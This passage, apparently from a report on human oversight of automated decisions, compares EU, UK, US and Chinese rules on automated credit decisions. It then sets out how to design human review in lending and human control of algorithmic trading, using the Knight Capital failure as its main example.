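For lenders, the more important part concerns the word "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if the lender has another effective and less intrusive way to decide. In theory, a lender with analysts always has another way. But if it receives 50,000 applications a month for small loans and each takes an analyst 20 minutes, it would need about 100 full-time analysts to do without automation. The Commission wanted lenders to be able to use the contract exception even where a person could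 have made the decision. This would give lenders more certainty, but the word "necessary" would then rule out few automated decisions.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. In April, an explanatory note from the Council's presidency, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise moved the Commission's point about necessity to a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law. Under that recital, automation could be necessary for a contract even if it was not the only way to decide. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) again started from a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions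 and kept the right to human intervention.

The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February. Until the institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies, and a lender that relies on the contract exception should be able to explain why it needs automation for that type of loan.

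### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now gone further than the Council would. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A lender may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

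The law still prohibits most fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. This can affect lenders that analyse applicants' bank transactions, because regular payments to a clinic or a union may reveal such information.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation. In its guidance, the ICO, the data protection regulator, expects reviewers to consider all the available information, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and have the authority to go against it. An analyst who reads the recommended approvals but accepts the recommended refusals without reading them may therefore be meaningfully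 involved only in the approvals.

Critics including the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, argue that the Act removes a protection. Under the old rule, a company had to show that an exception allowed it to automate the decision. Now it can usually go ahead, and the person affected has to object. Few refused borrowers are likely to do so, especially if they assume the computer is right. The government argued that the old rule discouraged useful automation and that the important safeguards would survive.

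The critics are right about the principle, but the change makes less practical difference to ordinary lenders than it sounds. A British lender could already use the contract exception and wait for applicants to ask for a person to review the decision, as lenders in the EU still can. Credit bureaus gain more because they rarely have a contract with the people they score. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but are not bound by it.

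### The United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. US federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person make or review a credit decision. The OCC's framework for examiners covers human oversight but does not create such a right.

A lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in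 2025, but the duty to give reasons did not depend on them because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The duty also covers business loans, with somewhat different procedures for larger firms.

Although nobody has to involve a person, the rule affects lenders that do. The commentary distinguishes three situations:

| How the lender refused the application | Where the stated reasons must come from |
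|---|---|
| The score alone led to the refusal | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score, but an employee then refused her | The factors the employee reviewed |
| The score fell in a grey band, and an employee then refused her | Both the score and the employee's assessment |

An analyst in the United States who refuses an application in the grey band, the equivalent of the German banks' yellow light, has to record her actual reason. If she writes "insufficient income" because it is first in a drop-down menu, when her real concern was an unexplained gap in employment, the lender has given a false reason.

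State authorities also enforce fair lending rules, and their role has grown since April 2025, when a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. Under this legal theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without good justification. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts. She alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, had not tested its models for disparate impact and had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. No court ruled on the allegations. The settlement requires Earnest to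 test its models and set up formal oversight of how it uses AI.

Involving a person in each decision would probably not have solved the main problem, because harm to a whole group is visible only in aggregate results. The attorney general also objected to human discretion, alleging that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary decisions by its employees.

California has one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Under its privacy regulations, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Companies that already use such software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, including most data about consumer loans. For a bank, the definition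 is therefore more useful as a model for its own policy than as a statement of its legal duties.

### China

In the EU and the UK, human review of an automated refusal usually begins when the applicant asks for it. In China, the banking regulator's 2020 rules on online lending require banks to have a manual review procedure as a necessary supplement to automatic approval by risk models. Each bank must specify which conditions trigger the review and how staff carry it out.

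This protects people who would never complain, and it can catch bad approvals, which borrowers are unlikely to challenge. A bank could use a distance or density test as one of its triggers. But the bank chooses the triggers, and if it sets them so narrowly that they catch one application in 10,000, it will review very little despite having a procedure on paper.

China's 2021 data protection law separately lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Chinese applicants therefore have these rights in addition to the bank's triggers.

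### What counts as meaningful involvement

| Place and law | When a person must take part | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards if the applicant asks | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | When a consumer asks, if the assessment involved automated processing | Explain the assessment, hear the consumer's view, and review the assessment and the decision |
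| EU: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | While the system is in use, but not necessarily in each case | Understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Afterwards if the applicant asks; usually before the decision if it is based on sensitive data | Weigh up the recommendation and all available information, and depart from the recommendation |
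| US: federal law | No general requirement | No legal test, but if an employee refuses the loan, the stated reasons must include the factors she actually reviewed |
| US: California, with most consumer loan data exempt | No approval of each case required; the test decides whether the rules on automated decisions apply | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision |
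| China: online lending rules | When a case meets the triggers that the bank has set | Check the case under the bank's own procedure; the rules set no detailed test |

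## Designing human review of credit decisions

Most of these laws let the lender choose which applications go to a human reviewer, how long she spends on each, what she sees and what she may decide.

### What people do in German consumer lending

German banks offer a well-documented example of how lenders divide this work. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper from the HIIG project described earlier, draws on a round table with 13 experts and later interviews with 19. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others included staff of SCHUFA, the financial regulator BaFin and debt advice services. The paper covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million, above which banks involve more people.

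Managers choose the rules of the traffic-light model, and IT staff program them. When customers apply in a branch, a front-desk adviser helps them enter their finances correctly, because input errors often cause applications to fail. The software combines the bank's own records, such as account transactions, with the credit bureau's score. The adviser generally follows a green or red light. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. Auditors and supervisors check the process later.

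Staff also take applications out of the automated process when the form does not fit the applicant. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and whose pension would start in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but by the software's rules he had no income. Online forms may give such a person no space to explain. Züger and colleagues call what the staff do "special case handling" and recommend that other automated systems allow for it too.

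The interviews also show how discretion can go wrong. A credit department can turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in his industry, which is very weak evidence about him. One interviewee had heard of a bank that refuses even consumer loans if an employee has a bad gut feeling, although everything on paper looks good.

The study is good evidence of how banks organise review, but it did not measure whether the analysts' loans turned out better. Züger and colleagues suggest comparing these arrangements with full automation.

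### Which cases to refer

Under the referral rule given earlier, a case goes to a person when the expected cost of the model's best decision exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors. That version counted every error alike, but in lending a bad approval costs far more than a bad refusal, so the calculation has to treat them separately. Let *p* be the chance of default, *L* the loss on a default and *G* the profit on a loan that the borrower repays. The expected cost of approving is *pL*, and that of refusing is (1 − *p*)*G*. The bank should refer the case if

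min[*pL*, (1 − *p*)*G*] > *c* + *apL* + *b*(1 − *p*)*G*

where *c* is the cost of a review, *a* the share of would-be defaulters whom the reviewer approves, and *b* the share of good borrowers whom she refuses.

The lender from earlier loses €9,500 on a default and earns €500 on a repaid loan. If a review costs €45, and the reviewer approves 40% of would-be defaulters and refuses 20% of good borrowers, review is worthwhile for default probabilities between 2.5% and 8.5%. At the 5% cut-off, the model's best decision has an expected cost of €475. With a review, the expected cost is €330, including the reviewer's errors, so the lender saves €145. The saving falls to zero at either end of the range.

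If the reviewer has no new information, she might approve 70% of would-be defaulters and refuse 35% of good borrowers. A reviewed case at the cut-off then costs €544, and no case is worth referring.

The range also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it values a wrong refusal at €1,000 to allow for the harm to the applicant, the cut-off rises to 9.5% and the range becomes 4.2% to 16.4%. Many of the extra cases are people the software would otherwise refuse without human review.

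All this assumes that *p* is roughly right. The bank therefore needs other reasons for referral as well, for cases where the score is doubtful or the applicant knows more than the file shows. A lender with 10,000 applications a month might refer these:

| Reason for referral | Why a person may help | Main objection | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score near the cut-off | Either decision has a high expected cost | She may have nothing to add to the figures | 1,300 |
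| Unusual or thin file, found with the tests described earlier | The score has few past cases behind it | She may have seen few such cases either | 300 |
| Conflicting documents | A phone call may show which one is right | Front-desk staff can settle many of these more cheaply | 200 |
| Refusal that the applicant contests | The applicant may know what the data leave out | Many people with a good case never complain | 180 |
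| Large loan | Each error costs more | Her own errors cost more too | 100 |

The objection about large loans is partly right. If every amount except the cost of the review is ten times as large, the range widens only a little, to between 1.8% and 9.4%, but the saving from a review at the cut-off rises from €145 to €1,855. Large loans near the cut-off should therefore be reviewed first.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

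Twelve reviewers with 130 hours each per month have 1,560 hours in total. If they look at all 10,000 applications, each one gets about nine minutes, too little time to read a set of accounts and phone the applicant. If they spend 45 minutes on each application, they can review 2,080, or about a fifth.

Short reviews make more sense when somebody has already gathered the facts. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) studied BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Its credit committees spent under five minutes on a typical application, but the loan officer who had collected the information in the field sat on the committee.

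The number of reviews determines how wide a band of scores the bank can refer. In the table, the other four reasons use 780 reviews, which leaves 1,300. If 500 applications fall within each percentage point of default probability around the cut-off, the full range from 2.5% to 8.5% contains about 3,000, but the team has time for a band only 2.6 points wide. The bank should refer the cases where a review saves most, those between 3.9% and 6.5%. At both edges of that band, a review saves about €82.

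A saving that large at the edges means the bank has too few reviewers. A thirteenth reviewer could handle another 173 cases a month and save about €13,000 more than her time costs. On these figures, the bank should keep hiring until it has about 22 reviewers and can cover the whole range.

Shortening each review to 30 minutes would let the team cover every case near the cut-off that is worth referring. But if hurried reviewers approve 50% of would-be defaulters instead of 40%, the monthly saving on those cases falls from about €147,000 to €127,000.

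A review team with no spare hours will fall behind in any busy month. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a referral rule that accounts for delay, so that the more cases are waiting, the more likely an error has to be before the system refers another. Its tests use maths and medical questions and assume that the experts are always right, which no lender can assume. In a bank, the rule would also mean that an application might get human review in March but not in April, just because the queue had grown. Keeping some hours spare costs money but treats applicants more evenly.

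Saketos and colleagues also give a reason to refer many cases of a new kind to human reviewers at first. Their system gets feedback on whether the model was right only from the cases it refers, so if it relies on the model too early, the model's errors may never be found. In lending, this applies mainly to refusals, because the bank eventually sees whether approved loans are repaid.

The bank can also match cases to reviewers. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, did this for fraud cases and reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. They used simulated analysts, though, and real ones may be less predictable.

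The mix of referred cases may cause errors. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, participants recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the mix was even. They seem to have expected a more even mix and doubted their correct answers. A credit reviewer could make the same mistake, because about 95% of applicants near a cut-off of 5% default risk will repay. If she expects half of them to be bad risks, she will refuse too many. Judging loans is very different from sorting galaxies, so the effect may not carry over, but lenders can easily tell reviewers the true proportion.

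### What to ask of the reviewer

People who don't know their role tend to redo the machine's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four co-design workshops, in which future users help design a tool. The 12 participants, psychologists and computer scientists with marking experience, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each.

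Most participants began by re-marking every answer, but found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. They preferred to look for answers the AI was likely to misjudge, or for students it had wrongly failed. One participant who focused on preventing unfair fails had a better experience than the rest of her group.

The groups then sketched the screen they wanted. All of them wanted to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each mark, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. Participants also wanted to know what they were responsible for, where the AI was weak and whether their work made a difference, and they wanted contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into 12 design considerations, such as showing reviewers the effect of their corrections. They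 did not test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors.

The right screen for reviewing lending decisions depends on the reviewer's job. An analyst who has 45 minutes for a referred application should redo the assessment, and she has to decide every case. Someone who monitors thousands of automatic approvals should not reassess each one, but a screen that shows them one at a time with an "accept" button encourages her to try. She needs a list that puts the most doubtful approvals first.

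### Whether the reviewer sees the score first

A reviewer who sees the score first may simply agree with it. If she sees it only after forming a view, she has to think for herself, but the review takes longer and she may overlook something the score would have helped her notice.

Paravisini and Schoar varied when credit committees saw an applicant's score in a four-month trial at eight BancaMia branches. They randomly assigned applications to three groups: in one the committee never saw a score, in another it saw the score from the start, and in the third it saw the score only after making a provisional decision. Without scores, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications, and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the loan officer back for more information. Seeing a score reduced the share left undecided by more than 40%.

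In the group with provisional decisions, three-quarters of the improvement came before committees saw the score, and they almost never changed their minds after seeing it. Expecting a score was apparently enough to make members use the information they already had. A bank may therefore lose little by showing the score late, as long as reviewers know it is coming. But BancaMia's score used only facts the loan officer had collected. A score that draws on unfamiliar data might change more decisions.

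Reviewers who form a view first can still be influenced by the model. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who made their own estimate first still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if both estimates are equally good, but not if the pathologist has spotted something that the AI missed. The initial answer is still useful because it shows what the AI changed, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out.

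A bank can't hide the score completely, because a reviewer who mostly gets borderline cases will guess that the next one is borderline too. But it can give her a specific question to answer, such as "Why do the tax return and the bank statements differ?", and show her the score only after she has recorded a provisional decision.

A reviewer who sees the model's output may decide better with a simple version than a precise one, unless she has information the model lacks. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 150 loan specialists simplified versions of real applications. Those who learned only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. But these specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so they did best by following it. A reviewer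 who has learned something from a phone call needs the exact figure, because she has to judge whether what she learned outweighs a 6% risk or a 30% one.

### What information to add

Giving reviewers new facts usually helps more than presenting existing ones differently, as the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests. The reviewer should be able to phone the applicant, ask for documents and speak to whoever took the application. Calls and visits take time, so a lender may want to ration them. *Out of Balance?* describes a company whose guidelines recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting with a small-business applicant, depending on the risk score.

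The evidence is less clear on whether the reviewer should see the model's reasons. In the loan experiments described earlier, explanations helped evaluators choose better when to disagree with the model, and Lu and Zhang also found less gender bias when evaluators had both explanations and a lot of information. However, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that a standard type of explanation tended to pull people towards the AI's answer when they estimated house prices. Showing the reasons and the score together, after the reviewer has made a provisional decision, keeps much of the benefit and limits this pull.

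The reviewer also has to tell a prediction from a rule. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps the probability of default, the reasons for it and the relevant lending policy separate. The model's raw probabilities differed from actual default rates by about 29 percentage points on average, and by about 6 points after a statistical correction. A 6-point error is still large for a lender with a 5% cut-off, and an analyst who trusts the figure may reach the wrong decision however carefully she reads the file. Tiwari tested the parts of the software but did not test whether it helps reviewers.

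Staff who add information can also distort it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. Loan officers whose pay depended on volume significantly manipulated ratings, even though the ratings used only hard information. Under a traffic-light system, an adviser might adjust an applicant's expenses until the light turns green, so the case would never reach an analyst. The software should therefore log every change to an application, and someone whose pay does not depend on sales should check a sample.

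### What the reviewer may decide

A bank that uses reviewers only to stop bad loans wastes their work on applicants the model would refuse. In the staffing example, those applicants account for about 750 of the 1,300 reviews near the cut-off. A reviewer who can approve them may favour people she knows or give in to sales pressure, as Chen and colleagues found at the Chinese lender. Banks can reduce both risks by assigning cases at random and setting pay that does not reward approvals.

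The reviewer should also be able to change the loan's terms. BancaMia's committees changed the amount in 92% of the applications they approved. A smaller loan can suit an applicant with a sound business who has asked for more than it can support.

Limits on overrides are harder to design. Tian Lu, who worked on *The Power of Disagreement*, told ASU News that banks should set rules for when staff may override the AI. The simplest rule caps the share of cases that each reviewer may override. But a cap applies whether or not the overrides are correct, and a reviewer who reaches a monthly cap by the 20th has to accept all the AI's errors for the rest of the month.

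It makes more sense to ask how strong the new evidence would have to be. Suppose the model gives an applicant an 8% chance of default and the cut-off is 5%. By Bayes' rule, a new fact justifies approval only if it is at least

(0.08/0.92) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 1.7

times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. For an applicant at 12% the figure is 2.6, and at 30% it is 8.1. A signed contract might well be 2.6 times as common among good borrowers, but a pleasant manner on the phone is not. A bank could let an analyst approve applicants alone up to 12% and require a second signature above that. If the score is high only because of a mistake in the data, staff should correct the mistake and run the model again, which is not an override at all.

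Reason codes are short standard labels for why a reviewer made a decision. They let the bank compare types of override and give analysts data for the next model. Busy reviewers tend to choose the first code they see, so a short list works best, with a sentence of explanation and a link to the evidence. A code such as "new fact, document attached" would also make it harder to refuse an applicant because a stranger in the same industry defaulted.

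### Second reviewers and appeals

A second reviewer can catch mistakes and favouritism. But if she spends 45 minutes on every case, the team's capacity falls from 2,080 cases to 1,040. Each reviewer may also rely on the other to be careful. Passing cases to a manager is expensive. BancaMia's regional managers earned at least four times as much as its loan officers, and each supervised between 15 and 80 offices.

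Much of the benefit of a second review may come from reviewers knowing that it could happen. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that regularly moved its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected a successor to take over wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news, because their careers would have suffered more if the successor had exposed a problem than if they had reported it themselves. A bank could therefore require a second reviewer for the largest loans, the boldest overrides and another 10% of cases chosen at random. If only the random cases needed a second review, the team could still handle about 1,890 applications.

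Appeals reach people whom the other triggers miss, such as an applicant with a clear red light and a wrong entry in her credit file. The applicant also does the work of supplying new information. But appeals favour confident and well-informed people, and HIIG found that consumers often have little idea why a lender decided as it did. Some appeals will also contain nothing new. The bank can ask for a fact or document that the first decision did not consider, but it should not require one where the law gives everyone a review. A different analyst should handle the appeal, and the bank should count how often appeals succeed. If half of freelancers' appeals succeed, the problem is probably in the model.

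### One application from start to finish

International Finance, a trade magazine, describes a hypothetical small business with a temporary loss from a supply problem but strong long-term contracts. Suppose the owner of such a business, a joinery, applies to the lender in the earlier examples for €15,000 to buy a saw. The joinery lost €18,000 last year after a decade of profits. The model estimates her chance of default at 6%, slightly above the cut-off, so the software refers her application to a human reviewer.

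It assigns the case to an analyst at random. He sees the file and a question, "Why are recent deposits high when the latest accounts show a loss?", but not the 6%. He reads for 15 minutes, then phones her. She says that her timber supplier went bankrupt, that she could deliver nothing for three months, and that she has had a new supplier since August.

The analyst has only her account so far, so he asks for evidence. She sends the insolvency notice, the new supply agreement and two contracts for fitted kitchens. One customer can cancel at a month's notice, so he counts only the other contract. He finds that it covers the repayments for most of the year, and records a provisional approval.

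The analyst now sees the model's 6% estimate of her chance of default and its two main reasons, last year's loss and the fall in sales. Both result from the supplier's bankruptcy, which is not in the model's data. To bring her below the cut-off, his evidence needs to be only 1.2 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. If it is three times as common, her chance of default is about 2%, and the bank can expect to earn about €290 on the loan. At 6%, it would expect to lose €100. The analyst can't know the true ratio, but even one well below three would bring her under the cut-off.

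The reviewer approves the loan, chooses the code "temporary loss, cause ended" and attaches the documents. The approval is within his limit, so it needs no second signature unless the random check selects it. The bank will learn little about the reviewer's judgement from whether this one borrower repays. Once it has 200 loans with the same code, it can see whether they default less often than the model predicted.

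If the owner had instead lost her main customers during those three months and had no new contracts, the analyst would have refused the loan and given that as the reason. The owner could then come back with a signed contract, and a different analyst would know from the file what had been missing.

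## Designing human control of automated trading

The analyst who reviewed the joinery's loan had time to read for 15 minutes and then phone the owner. People overseeing trading systems rarely have that long. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes an extreme case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In August 2012, a faulty system at the broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. If a person took ten seconds to approve each trade, Knight would have needed about 15,000 people to keep up.

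With slower strategies, a trader may have time to approve each order, but this does not replace other controls. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets an order's timing, price or size, even if a trader authorises every order.

People therefore make their decisions before and after the orders go out. They approve a strategy, set its limits, watch it run, stop it if something looks wrong and decide when it may start again. Software does the checking in between:

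| Control | What software should do by itself | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run the tests and record the results | Whether the strategy may go live |
| Price and size limits | Block any order over a limit | The limits, and rare exceptions |
| Position and loss limits | Block orders that would add to an excessive position | The limits, and how to reduce the position |
| Real-time alerts | Flag unusual activity within seconds | What the activity means |
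| Kill switch | Stop trading after a clear breach | Whether to stop in unclear cases, and when to restart |
| Review afterwards | Match the firm's records with the exchange's | What went wrong and what to change |

Software should act alone when a number alone shows that something is wrong and delay is expensive. Blocking an order needlessly usually costs little, because someone can release it a minute later. A person is more useful when the numbers could have several explanations, as with a sudden fall in prices.

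### The US and EU rules

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the main US rule in this area. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers use their connection. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these financial checks and cannot hand them to the customer whose orders they might block. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

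*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed and covers each of the controls in the table. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

Both rules require software to block bad orders. The EU regulation also requires people to make several decisions, such as approving an algorithm before its first use.

### Testing and approval

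Under the EU regulation, someone designated by senior management must authorise every new trading algorithm and every substantial update. Staff must test each one separately from the live system. Before launch, they must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. Once a year, they must check that the firm's systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades from the previous six months.

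The person who approves an algorithm will never see most of its orders, so she needs to know how much it could lose before a limit stops it. Suppose software blocks further buying once the algorithm holds $20 million of shares. If the shares could fall 8% before anyone managed to sell them, a fault might cost about $1.6 million. Without a position limit, she can't estimate the worst case.

It can be hard to tell when an algorithm has changed enough to need a new approval. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. If a firm retrains a model every week and its average order grows by 2% each time, the orders will be nearly three times as large after a year, although no single update looked important. The firm can catch this growth by comparing each version with the last approved version rather than the previous week's.

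The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten principal trading firms, which mostly trade with their own money. The firms introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Some firms tested their algorithms for too narrow a range of market conditions. Tests on past prices also leave out how other firms would react.

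### Limits on price and size

EU firms must use price collars, which block orders too far from a reference price, and must cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to the exchange. These limits can be hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, or soft blocks, which produce a warning that the trader can dismiss.

ESMA does not regard a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, even with someone else's consent. Changing the limit should require a proper review that involves the risk and compliance departments. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order's details.

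Sometimes a blocked order is legitimate. The EU regulation lets a firm send it anyway, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. This is one of the few points in fast trading where a human in the loop makes sense, because the order has already stopped and someone has time to review it.

The right limit on an order's value depends on how much the share trades. A $5 million order is 1% of a day's trading in a share that trades $500 million a day, but a full day's trading in one that trades $5 million. Firms can therefore set a second limit as a percentage of average daily volume. ESMA also expects them to count how often each limit blocks an order. A limit offers little protection if staff raise it every time it blocks an order, and one that has never blocked an order may be too high.

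Checking orders one at a time is not enough, because an execution algorithm can split a "parent" order into small "child" orders that are each within the limits even if their total is absurdly large. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, the child orders and the running total of the child orders.

### Limits on positions and losses

A position limit caps how much a firm may hold. To work, it has to count orders the firm has sent that have not yet traded. Suppose a desk with a $10 million limit holds $8 million of shares and has three open buy orders of $1.5 million each. If the software counts only completed trades, it will allow another $2 million order. If all four orders then trade, the desk will hold $14.5 million. The EU regulation requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

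Loss limits catch problems that position limits miss, such as a strategy that repeatedly buys high and sells low without holding a large position. But they trigger only after the firm has lost money, and a breach doesn't show whether the cause was a software fault or a bad day in the market. Software can usually block new risk safely at a loss limit. Selling everything automatically is riskier, because the limit is most likely to trigger when prices are low and buyers are scarce, so a person should normally decide how to reduce the position.

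### Real-time alerts

The EU regulation requires a firm's systems to produce an alert within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor the trading. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the second role, and thinks an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

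A fast alert is of little use among hundreds of others. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, Britain's banking supervisor, describes an example at Citigroup's London broker in May 2018. A client wanted to move a shareholding from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the buy order and resent part of it, but did not see the alert about the sell order until after the closing auction. The purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it fell back the next morning.

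The monitoring screen did not link the two orders or rank the alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. A firm should rank alerts by the amount at stake, combine those with the same cause and name the person who must respond. It can test this by sending simulated alerts, as a bank plants errors in credit files, and measuring how long staff take to act.

### The kill switch and the restart

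EU firms must be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately. They must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, since otherwise they might have to halt all their automated trading to stop one faulty algorithm. If an outside supplier runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

Staff who see something odd will want to understand it before they stop trading, but waiting can be expensive. Let *p* be the chance that there is a real fault, *d* the loss per minute if there is, *m* the minutes needed to find out and *s* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping first is cheaper if

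*p* > *s* / (*s* + *dm*).

Suppose a fault would cost $10 million a minute, checking for one takes three minutes, and a needless stop costs $200,000 in lost business. The firm should stop trading before investigating if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 0.7%. If a needless stop would cost $5 million, the threshold rises to about 14%.

Stopping an algorithm partway through a trade can be expensive. If a firm has bought $50 million of futures and sold only $20 million of the matching shares when the switch cancels the rest, it is left with an unintended $30 million exposure. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, and to have other ways of managing the remaining orders and positions.

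Restarting calls for more caution than stopping. Everyone who monitors trading should be able to stop it, but only a few people should be able to restart it. Under the EU regulation, a trading system whose algorithm repeats the same trade a preset number of times must switch itself off until a designated employee re-enables it. Before restarting, that employee should know what caused the problem, which positions remain and whether the repair has reached every machine. It is sensible to restart with lower limits, as with a new algorithm.

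### Review afterwards

EU firms must compare their own trading records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where those records are available in real time. This can reveal trades that a firm does not know it has made. People then have to find the cause, and they should also check whether other systems could cause similar errors. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live prices. Knight repaired that system, but the SEC found that the firm did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

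Limits also need an owner who reviews them regularly. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten firms reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. The FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances that they would improve. The ten were specialist firms and don't represent all traders. Banks with older, more complicated systems may do worse.

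### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

The eighth server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code. The new code reused the signal that had activated the old code. When customers' orders carrying this signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, it sent out child orders without stopping.

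The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old code. The market opened at 9:30, which left almost 90 minutes to investigate. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. An alarm that named a person and required a reply would have been much more likely to prompt an investigation in time.

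Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or produce alerts, and it lagged when volume was high. Knight's price collar did not apply to these orders.

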